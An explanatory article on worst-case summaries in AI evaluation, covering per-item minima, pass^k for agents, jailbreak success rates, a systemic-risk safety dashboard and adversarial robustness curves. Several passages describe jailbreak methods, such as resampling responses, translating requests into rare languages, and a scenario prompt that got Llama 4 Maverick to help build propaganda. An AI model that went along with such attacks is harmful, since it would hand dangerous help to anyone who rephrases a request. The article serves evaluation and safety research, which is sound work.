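# Worst-case envelopes as summaries of AI system behaviour across many test conditions

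## What a worst-case envelope is and how it is computed

A worst-case envelope summarises test results by keeping, at each point, the worst result under any of the test conditions. Evaluators can put the same question to an AI system in several wordings, with or without some disturbance, or several times in the same form, and the scores will often differ. They usually report the average of these scores rather than the worst. The envelope is a list of numbers if the points are individual test questions, and a curve if they are increasing levels of a disturbance.

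Most of the research concerns large language models, which produce text in reply to a written prompt, and agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Evaluators have used both kinds of summary on them for years. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) measured the accuracy of 30 models as an average over test questions. To measure robustness, it altered each question with misspellings, changes of capitalisation and other minor changes, and kept the model's worst result across the versions of that question. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, scored 72.6% on one question-answering test by ordinary accuracy and 38.9% when only the worst result for each question counted. Part of such a drop comes from the model's sensitivity to the alterations and part from taking the minimum, which can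 never be higher than the average of the same scores.

### Probes, conditions and judges

A probe here is a simple behavioural test. (In interpretability research, the word means a classifier that reads a model's internal activations.) *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a typical probe made up of 20 choices between two defensible options, such as whether to rent or buy, or whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The model must answer yes or no, and its answers are scored by exact match.

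A condition is a setting under which evaluators run the probe, such as a wording, a language, a scenario, or a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before the user's message). For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates three kinds: repeated runs on identical input, reworded instructions, and infrastructure faults such as timeouts and rate limits. The three can interact. An agent may perform consistently under ideal conditions but become unreliable when its instructions are reworded, so results under one kind of condition do not reliably predict results under another.

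A judge then decides whether each response counts as a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a judge as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 0 or 1. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches the response for certain strings, or another language model. They distinguish the judge from the criterion, which is roughly what an expert would decide when applying the stated policy. The judge only approximates this criterion, often badly.

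A score matrix is a table with one row for each test item, one column for each condition, and the judge's score in each cell.

### Why one system gives different results

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

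In practice, the same prompt can yield different tokens when a server processes it alone and when it processes it in a batch with other users' requests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why. Computers round at each step when they add decimal numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and fast software chooses that order based on the shape of the batch. The totals differ only in their last digits, but if two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, adds that the calculation is often perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the batch changes between runs. A tester who sends requests to a shared server can't control which batch a request joins.

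The effect shows up in agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, with temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. All 15 had low outcome consistency, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on some of the five runs.

Wording is a different sort of cause because its effects can be systematic. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of models that select genes from a fixed table of results, found prompts that each gave very stable lists over repeated runs, though the lists differed between prompts. For two closely related prompts, the overlap between the lists ranged from nearly complete to minimal, depending on the model. The two prompts differed a little in emphasis, so some of the disagreement may be a proper response to different instructions. Still, a tester who only repeated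 one prompt would have seen stable results and missed the disagreement.

Such shifts can be large. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured how often the factual answers of three small open models collapsed under pressure, comparing one standard script with twelve new wordings by two independent writers. On average, the new wordings produced less collapse than the script, by 13.2 percentage points in Qwen 3.5 4B and by 22.3 and 29.0 points in the other two models. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the results for individual wordings ranged from 22.2 points below the script to 8.3 points above it. The standard script was already a fairly harsh condition, but running it alone could not have shown this. On the yes-or-no probe about cats and houses, the question was also reworded as a bid for agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"), and the resulting change in the endorsement rate ranged from a 32-point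 rise to a 32-point fall across 45 models.

Some conditions have little effect, and others affect only some systems. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with tool faults and changes in data formats, but some handled reworded instructions much better than others. On the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no significant effect of the prompt on any of eight models over 1,037 questions. The frontier models scored 97–99% whether they had no special prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. These results compare averages, though, and a model can have the same average under two conditions while getting different items right.

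### Three ways to summarise one table

Suppose an evaluator runs four pass/fail items under three conditions, with 1 for a pass.

| Item | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Worst in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The overall mean is 75%, because nine of the twelve cells are passes. The worst-condition score is the lowest column average. Every column averages 75%, so this score is also 75%. The per-item worst case is the average of the lowest scores in each row. Only item A, one of the four items, passes under every condition, so this score is 25%.

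The last two scores both take a minimum and an average, but in opposite order. The order matters here because the system fails a different item under each condition. The conditions are equally hard, so the worst-condition score equals the score under every condition.

The three numbers always fall in the same sequence. Write s(i, c) for the score of item i under condition c. An item's lowest score cannot exceed its score under any particular condition:

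min over c of s(i, c) ≤ s(i, c), for every c.

Averaging both sides over the items leaves the mean of the minima on the left and the average of column c on the right. That holds for every column, so it holds for the lowest one. The lowest column average, in turn, cannot exceed the average of all the column averages, which is the overall mean when the table has no gaps and every cell counts equally. Hence

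per-item worst case ≤ worst-condition score ≤ overall mean.

The first two are equal when the same condition is worst for every item. The last two are equal when all conditions have the same average, as they do in the table.

With pass/fail scores, the per-item worst case also has a floor. The share of items that fail under at least one condition cannot exceed the sum of the conditions' failure rates. In the table that sum is three times 25%, so at most 75% of items can fail somewhere and the per-item worst case must be at least 25%. It is exactly 25% because no item fails twice. If all three failures had been on item B, the per-item worst case would be 75%, but every column would still average 75%, so the column averages alone cannot distinguish these two systems. The averages limit the worst case to a much narrower range when accuracy is high. At 97% under each of three conditions, roughly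 the bottom of the frontier models' range on the LSAT, the per-item worst case must be between 91% and 97%.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, offers a way to measure how closely real score matrices resemble the table. The local span is the gap between an item's best and worst score, averaged over items. The global span is the gap between the best and worst column averages. By the argument above, the global span can't exceed the local span. One minus the ratio of the global span to the local span gives the share of item-level variation that a ranking of conditions misses. In the table, three of the four items swing between 0 and 1, so the local span is 75 points. The global span is zero, so the share is 100%.

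Sadrieh computed this share for four language models on eleven test sets, using 5 to 15 prompt templates for each, and found an average of 54%. The share was above 70% on tests of logical inference (ANLI) and word meaning (WiC), but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every item. It was also lower for the larger model in each family, falling from about 66% to 41% for Qwen and from 57% to 53% for Llama. The worst-condition score therefore carries some information about individual items, but on most of these test sets it misses much of the variation.

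The per-item worst case goes by several names. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) adds ten paraphrases to each query, takes the worst, best and average result over the eleven wordings, and averages each of these over the queries. For agents that operate a computer, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated runs as the conditions. Its Pass^1 is the average success rate per run, and its Pass^n is the fraction of tasks the agent completes on all n runs. If the three columns of the table were three runs of one agent, Pass^1 would be 75% and Pass^3 would be 25%.

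Other robustness scores are based on averages, although the name might suggest otherwise. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. If condition 1 in the table is the original wording and the other two are paraphrases, the ratio is 75% over 75%, so the system gets a perfect score even though three out of four items fail under at least one wording. For consistency over repeated runs, they take each task's success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes half the time. For the table, this gives about 0.33. A reader who sees the word "robust" therefore needs to know at which step the averaging took place.

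### When a high score means harm

Safety tests often score something bad, so the worst result is the highest. One such score is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge scores as having produced the unwanted behaviour. An attack here is usually a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For these scores, every minimum becomes a maximum and the inequality reverses, so the mean of the maxima is at least the highest column average, which is at least the overall mean. Replacing each cell of the table by one minus its value describes the same behaviour and gives 25% for the mean, 25% for the worst condition and 75% for the per-item worst case.

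An attack success rate can be an average or a worst case, depending on how it is computed. With one response per request, it is a plain average. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common formula that counts a request as a success if any of up to K responses passes the judge. This gives the fraction of requests, not responses, that succeed. It is the per-item worst case, except that higher values are worse. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the choice between such rules as a separate aggregation step, which determines what the rate estimates.

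The choice of how to sample and select responses can change an attack success rate from 0% to 100%. In the main benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2-7B had a rate of 0% on 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, still with no jailbreak, and counted an attack as successful if the response selected from those 100 passed the judge, the rate was 100% under a keyword judge and 50% under a language-model judge.

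Those two figures suggest that the judge matters as much as the aggregation. In another of their tests, the attack was to translate the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and keep the most successful of the four attempts. Across 150 combinations of request and model, the success rate was 96.0% with the keyword judge and 2.7% with the language-model judge. The keyword judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

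### The response spectrum, a parallel from engineering

Earthquake engineers use a summary with the same mathematical form, called a *response spectrum*. ATIS's glossary of telecommunications terms defines it as a plot of the maximum responses of simple damped oscillators to the same shaking, against the oscillators' frequencies. The similarity does not imply that AI evaluators took the idea from engineering.

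Each oscillator is a weight on a spring with some friction, fixed to a moving base. Its natural period is the time it takes to swing back and forth once when left alone. COMSOL's *Response Spectrum Analysis Theory*, from the documentation of an engineering simulation program, sets out the calculation. For one record of ground acceleration a(t), the movement of the weight relative to the base obeys

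acceleration + 2ζω × velocity + ω² × displacement = −a(t),

where ω is the natural frequency (2π divided by the period) and ζ measures the damping. Only these two numbers matter, whatever the oscillator's mass or stiffness. The engineer solves the equation for the full length of the record and a little beyond, then keeps the largest displacement in either direction:

S(ω, ζ) = max over t of |u(t)|,

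where u(t) is the displacement at time t. Repeating this for many oscillators and plotting each peak against the natural period gives the spectrum. Engineers make similar plots for velocity and acceleration.

A designer who knows a building's natural period can read the expected peak response off the curve. According to CSI, a maker of structural-analysis software, stiff structures with short periods undergo more acceleration and flexible ones with long periods undergo more displacement, so the curve helps designers choose a type of structure early on. CSI also describes a second layer of enveloping, in which engineers draw one smooth curve to cover the peak response at each period.

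The spectrum records the size of each peak but not its timing, which causes trouble for real buildings because they vibrate in more than one way. Each of these modes behaves like one oscillator, so the engineer can look up a peak for each. The US nuclear regulator's draft review plan (NRC, 1996) notes that the modes generally do not reach their maxima at the same time, and that engineers must combine the maxima by a procedure that approximates or bounds the true response.

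Plain addition of the peaks is right only if all the modes reach them at the same moment. Otherwise it overestimates the response, often by a lot. The common alternative is the square root of the sum of the squares:

R = √(R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ²).

Two modes with peaks of 3 and 4 centimetres give 5 centimetres by this rule and 7 by addition. The rule assumes that the modes are statistically independent, an assumption CSI considers suitable when their periods differ by more than 10%. For closer periods, engineers use the complete quadratic combination, which adds terms for the correlation between modes. Very stiff modes move in step with the ground and with each other, so plain addition is correct for them. *Combining Modal Responses and Spatial Components in Seismic Response Analysis* (third revision, October 2012) is the NRC's guide to the methods it accepts for nuclear plants.

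In the comparison with AI testing, moments in time correspond to conditions and oscillators to test items. The per-item worst case is then the plain average of each item's worst score, even though those scores may come from different conditions. In the table above, no single condition produced 25%, as critics of envelopes point out. Whether this is a mistake depends on the quantity wanted. An engineer is estimating the total movement of one building during one earthquake, and peaks from different moments do not belong in that total. But 25% is the correct figure for an evaluator who wants the share of items that pass under every condition.

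## The case for reporting the worst score on each test item

Evaluators who report the worst score on each item usually think one failure matters even when the system does well on the same item in other wordings or on other runs.

People usually ask a chatbot a question once and act on the reply. Finding the best wording normally requires testing many candidates on a large set of questions with known answers, and *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* points out that someone with a single question can't do this. If the user's wording is a random draw from those tested, the average is the score to expect, but it doesn't show how bad the reply could be with an unlucky wording.

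The argument is stronger for safety tests. Suppose a model refuses ten wordings of a request for help with a weapon and complies with the eleventh. It refuses 91% of the time, but anyone can keep rewording the request until the model complies. Even if each person tries only once, when 50 people each pick one of the eleven wordings at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them gets the help.

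An average also doesn't show how failures are spread across items. A model that complies with one wording of every harmful request can have the same refusal rate as a model that complies with every wording of a few requests. The two models differ in their per-item worst scores, and a developer would probably fix their problems in different ways.

This argument assumes that every wording makes the same request, since otherwise a failure on one wording is not a failure on the item. It also assumes that failures do significant harm. When a poor reply does little harm, as with a dull birthday poem, the average score over many uses may be more useful.

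### The minimum in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*

Liang and colleagues gave the per-item worst case a formula in 2022. Let x₁ to xₙ be the test items, yᵢ the correct answer to item i, and T₁ to Tₖ the transformations, such as adding misspellings. If m scores an answer against the correct one, then

robustness = (1/n) × Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

With right-or-wrong scoring, a model gets credit for an item only if it answers the original and every transformed version correctly. Its robustness score therefore can never exceed its ordinary accuracy.

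The researchers used mild transformations to find out whether the small flaws in real user input matter. They left out adversarial attacks, which need many queries adapted to each model, so their worst case is the worst of a short, fixed list of transformations. They limited the measure to tasks such as classification and question answering because, for long texts, they could not easily say how the correct answer should change with the input.

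They used the same minimum to measure fairness, by changing the dialect of a text or the gender of the people in it. On two test sets, they also checked whether a model changed its answer when an alteration changed the correct answer. A model that ignored most of its input might give steady answers despite misspellings, but it would fail this check.

### Eleven wordings of one request

Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising when the input contains misspellings. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* tested fluent paraphrases instead. Its benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, starts from a condensed set of varied user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people reviewed them all and corrected any that had changed the meaning or used unnatural English.

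Seven models answered all eleven wordings. GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better, so a score of 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 16.3% | 4.4% | 15.3% | 36.6% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.5% | 5.4% | 20.0% | 39.9% |
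| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 4.2% | 21.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6% | 5.4% | 19.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.5% | 4.8% | 24.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6% | 8.7% | 31.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2% | 9.4% | 29.2% | 54.9% |

Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst wording of each request, 45.48 points below its score with the best wording. It was slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with the best wordings but nearly always lost to it with the worst. Scores on the original wording were a poor guide to worst scores. Mistral 7B was eight points ahead of Gemma 2B on the original wording, but its worst score was slightly lower.

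The worst wording can be a different paraphrase for each request, so no single style of writing produced 9.38% on the whole test. Some of the gap may also come from chance variation in the replies and grades.

The worst score also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. The researchers recalculated it for every subset of the eleven wordings and averaged the results by subset size. Llama 2 70B scored 29.2% with one wording, 21.0% with two, 14.0% with five and 9.9% with ten. They considered ten paraphrases enough because the score was levelling off, but the eleventh wording still lowered it by about half a point. A worst score without the number of wordings is therefore hard to interpret.

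Evaluators can't simply find the bad wordings once and reuse them, because models mostly don't share them. The three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, compared with about 1% if each worst wording were picked at random from the eleven. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording for 13%, compared with about 9% at random. The models' full rankings of the wordings hardly agreed either. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.24 for the seven models, and it would average about 0.14 for seven unrelated rankings.

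The researchers also tried to use the model itself to predict which wordings would score badly. The probability the model assigned to a wording did not predict its score, and a small network trained on the model's internal activations did little better than chance. When shown the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to a better reply, Llama 2 70B chose correctly 59% of the time, and the other three models tested did so 50% to 51% of the time. An evaluator who wants the worst score therefore has to run each model on each wording.

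Raising the worst score proved difficult. Having Llama 2 70B rewrite the requests in its preferred wording cut its worst score from 9.4% to 1.0%. A voting method that averages the model's next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings to produce one shared reply scored 31.4%, slightly above the model's ordinary average. For Llama 2 13B, the shared reply scored 17.3%, well below that model's average of 24.0%. Voting also multiplies the computation needed and replaces the best replies along with the worst.

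### Whether newer models have outgrown the problem

All seven of those models are now old. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied several families of small changes to six multiple-choice tests and included two newer commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. For each family, it reports the drop in accuracy under the most harmful change, averaged over the six tests. Under the worst paraphrase, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and GPT-5 lost 5.7. Under the worst change to individual words, such as typos or deleted words, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points and GPT-5 lost 9.3. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures may understate what it can do.

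These losses look small beside a gap of 45 points, but they are based on worst-condition scores, which can miss much of the variation in individual items. Romanou and colleagues also found that the same question switching between right and wrong accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in correctness for the commercial models and about half for most of the open-weight ones. They ran each version once, so this share includes random variation as well as the effect of differences between versions.

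Having Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy but only slightly reduced its average loss under the most harmful word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Larger models don't reliably score more consistently across wordings. Among the Llama 2 models, the average score rose with size, but the spread across wordings was wider in the 13B and 70B models than in the 7B model. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) found the same tendency within several model families. When its tests added irrelevant but plausible alternatives to a problem, the Hermes 70B model's score fell by 0.126 on the study's scale and the 405B model's fell by 0.208. Rabanser and colleagues found that the latest frontier agents handle reworded instructions modestly better than earlier ones. The newest models therefore seem to handle fluent paraphrases better, but not well enough for an evaluator to assume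 that one wording represents the rest.

### Success on every one of k runs

The same reasoning applies when the wording stays fixed and results vary only by chance. A customer-service agent that handles a refund correctly on four runs out of five will fail one customer in five. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in simulated retail and airline customer service, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is instead the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out a correct attempt.

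If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all groups of k observed runs that contain no failure. When k equals n there is only one such group, which gives the Pass^n score used for computer-use agents.

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of those runs avoids both failures, so pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, although the agent succeeded 80% of the time. Pass@8 for the same runs is 100%.

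Agarwal and colleagues take the 2.2% too literally when they read it as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80% and the runs are independent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, for pass@k, that the formula averages over groups of runs already observed, which are not the same as k future runs.

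The estimate is still correct on average. With ten runs and k = 8, it can only be 0% (seven successes or fewer), 2.2% (eight), 20% (nine) or 100% (ten). For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the estimates average 17% over many evaluations. But on a single task, a ninth success moves the estimate from 2.2% to 20%, so pass^8 is better suited to averages over many tasks.

Evaluators can't calculate pass^k from the average success rate alone. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 17%, while an agent that always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth has the same average but a pass^8 of 80%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general rule that if the runs share a hidden circumstance that makes them all more or less likely to succeed, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k. A large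 gap between the two numbers is a sign that the runs are not independent.

*τ-bench* itself compared agents mainly by average success rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what an agent can do, and criticises many studies for reporting only the average success rate, often from a single run.

Repeated runs reveal failures that a single run misses. Agarwal and colleagues tested a customer-support agent built on GPT-5.2 with simulated users of different personalities, such as impatient or anxious ones, and ran each combination of task and personality 16 times. The agent succeeded on every run of two kinds of task, paying bills and withdrawing money. When it checked whether a customer was eligible for a refund, it succeeded on 88–94% of runs, but pass^8, the estimated chance that eight runs all succeed, was between 23% and 50%. In an earlier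 test that ran the refund task once with each personality, every run had received a passing grade. A pass^8 of 50% corresponds to only one failure in 16 runs, and 23% to two.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, shows how much consistency across repeated attempts varies between systems. It counts a task towards pass^3 only if every decision is correct on all three attempts, and towards pass@3 if this happens on at least one. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass^3 of 31% and a pass@3 of 54%, so it solved nearly a quarter of the tasks on some attempts but not others. On a group of tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra's two scores were equal. It solved each task on either all three attempts or none, so the average, minimum and maximum were the same.

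### The Systemic Risk Index

The fullest use of the per-item worst case in safety testing is a public dashboard called the Systemic Risk Index. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built it around four risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. The index draws 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and covers 18 models. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means safer.

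Each model first answers the items as published. These results serve only as a reference, because a model may have seen public test items during training. The score comes from five altered versions of each item:

- a paraphrase
- a change of register, from formal to casual or the reverse
- a change of framing, such as turning "do this" into "how would one do this?"
- a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider its reply
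- an agentic scenario, in which a system prompt and invented documents surround the request

Hermes 4 70B, a model that rarely refuses, writes the paraphrases, register changes and scenarios. If the benchmark supplies a fixed grading rule, that rule is used to grade the replies. Otherwise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna grade them independently. On a sample of up to 95 replies, each of these two models agreed with human graders about as closely as the humans agreed with each other.

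The average view gives the four rewordings together and the scenario equal weight. The worst-case view gives the per-item worst case over the five versions. Switching from the average to the worst case lowered every model's score, by between 14.8 and 36.6 points. Seven of the 18 models show the range:

| Model | Original items | Rewordings | Scenarios | Average | Per-item worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
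| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

For all 18 models, the average score over the four rewordings was within 3.5 points of the score on the original items. These averages hide the effect of wording on individual items. The lowest score on each item shows that many items which score well in most versions score badly in at least one.

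The strongest case for reporting the worst score comes from comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 3.7 Flash. Their averages are almost identical, at 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 49.3. Comparing the models on their weaker stage would be misleading because it would rank Qwen lower, as its scenario score of 64.3 is below both of Llama's stage scores. Qwen is clearly weak in scenarios, but Llama's scores vary more between versions of the same item. That variation could come from sensitivity to wording or from randomness in the replies, which the index can't separate because it records only one score per version.

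A model can get a low worst-case score without having given dangerous help. The manipulation category includes questions about approval of political leaders and agreement with authoritarian statements, and the loss-of-control category uses a single benchmark of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power or survival. The index also doesn't penalise models for refusing legitimate requests, so a model that refused every request would do very well on cyber offence. Emmerson and colleagues display a separate test of whether models refuse legitimate security questions but leave it out of the score.

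### Whether the rewordings kept the original harm

A failure on a reworded item counts against a model only if the new version still tests the same harm. Emmerson and colleagues checked this with one human rater, who compared 96 altered items with their originals without knowing how the models had answered. The rater judged that 80 (83%) tested the same harm. The sample covered paraphrases, changes of register, and scenarios, with eight pairs of each type per risk category.

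| Change | Weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Register | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Scenario | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Manipulation items did worst, with only half of the paraphrases and half of the register changes keeping the original harm. These rates are rough, because four successes in eight pairs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

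A faulty paraphrase does more damage to a minimum than to an average. It carries an eighth of an item's weight in the index's average but can determine the item's whole score if the minimum is used. Errors in opposite directions also don't cancel in the minimum. A paraphrase that makes a request easier to refuse raises the score for that wording, which doesn't affect the minimum. But if a paraphrase makes the request look innocent, the model may answer, and a judge applying the original criterion may record a failure, which the minimum would then reflect.

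The more versions an item has, the more likely it is that at least one is faulty. If paraphrases and register changes each keep the original harm half the time, at most half of the manipulation items have both versions intact, and only a quarter do if the faults are independent. The worst-case scores for manipulation may therefore be too low, but the audit is too small to estimate by how much. The scores for the other categories are more reliable, although three of the eight weapons scenarios also changed the harm.

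A version of a request that keeps the harm may still change more than the wording. In one published example, Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to build a propaganda system but complied inside a scenario. The scenario's system prompt described an assistant that carries out tasks without ethical constraints, even though the instructions for writing scenarios ruled out conduct rules and compliance language. The failure is real, but it shows how the model behaves when an operator asks it to drop its restraint, not when a user simply phrases a request unusually.

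Other evaluators have checked their rewordings more closely. People reviewed every paraphrase in RobustAlpacaEval. Romanou and colleagues found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the necessary information, though preserving a multiple-choice question is easier than preserving the intent behind a manipulative request. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) paraphrases harmful requests by machine-translating them into another language and back. It flags versions that are nearly identical to the original or too different from it, and a language model then judges whether each version keeps the original intent. If evaluators remove the failed versions before taking the minimum, those versions can't set an item's score.

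### What readers understood of the worst-case score

The Systemic Risk Index is meant for journalists, policy analysts and the public, so its value depends partly on whether they understand a worst-case score. Its dashboard lets readers switch between the average and the worst case and trace each rating to the benchmarks behind it. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements about it on a five-point scale.

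Twenty of the 21 volunteers agreed that they understood what the score represents, and 17 said they could tell whether they were looking at an average or a worst case. Fourteen said they understood how that choice can change the interpretation of a company's ranking. Only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent, and 12 said the dashboard made clear that one score is not enough to call an organisation safe. The volunteers were a convenience sample and rated their own understanding without being tested, so their actual understanding may be lower.

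## The case for a worst-case curve over increasing disturbance

Under the per-item worst case, an item fails if any condition causes a failure, whether that condition is a typing error or an elaborate misleading scenario. A harsher list of conditions can therefore lower a system's score even though the system hasn't changed. Researchers who test image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories such as "cat" or "truck", avoid this by measuring the size of each disturbance and plotting a curve of the worst result at each size.

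### Perturbation budgets and robust accuracy

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values that usually run from 0 to 255. Small changes to these values can make a classifier mislabel an image that looks the same to a person. The changes to one image are together called a perturbation, and the perturbation budget, written ε, is the maximum size the evaluator allows.

To give a perturbation a size, the evaluator has to combine thousands of small changes into one number. There are four usual ways of doing this, called norms:

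- ℓ0 counts the values that changed
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value

A common budget under ℓ∞ is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale.

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to that size. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy. Evaluators can't try every perturbation, so they use attacks, which search for a small change that causes an error. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the classifier's output would respond to a slight change in each colour value. If the attack finds no error, the image counts as robust, but a better attack might have found one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

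### Why a single budget can mislead

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, and they call this plot a security evaluation curve. They illustrate it with two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate on clean images but loses accuracy faster as the perturbations grow. They also give a real example from the vision system of a humanoid robot. A defence that rejected unfamiliar-looking inputs caused a few extra errors on clean images and helped against small perturbations, but not against larger ones. A test at a single small perturbation size would have made the defence look better than it was.

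Later work also argued against single budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing them with curves and examined how much the curves depend on the choice of norm. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) tested five classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Three measurements, each at a single reasonable budget, ranked the classifiers differently, and the full curves showed why.

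Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, advised the US Department of Defense to ask for worst-case curves over increasing disturbance. They would accept a few more errors on clean data in return for a model that degrades gradually. They wanted evaluators to report results under both random perturbations, which estimate average robustness, and worst-case perturbations, which expose vulnerabilities.

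### AutoAttack and the worst result over four attacks

A worst-case curve is only as reliable as the attack used to find the errors. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two follow the gradient to push the classifier towards an error within the disturbance budget. A third, FAB, also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs no gradients. An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds, so AutoAttack measures the worst case for each image, with the attacks as the conditions.

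Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers with published robust accuracies. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

One CIFAR-10 classifier shows why a mixture of attacks helps. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The two gradient-following attacks reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. FAB found no errors beyond those the classifier already made on clean images. When an image counted as correct only if the classifier withstood all four attacks, accuracy was 18.5%. This was lower than under any single attack because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

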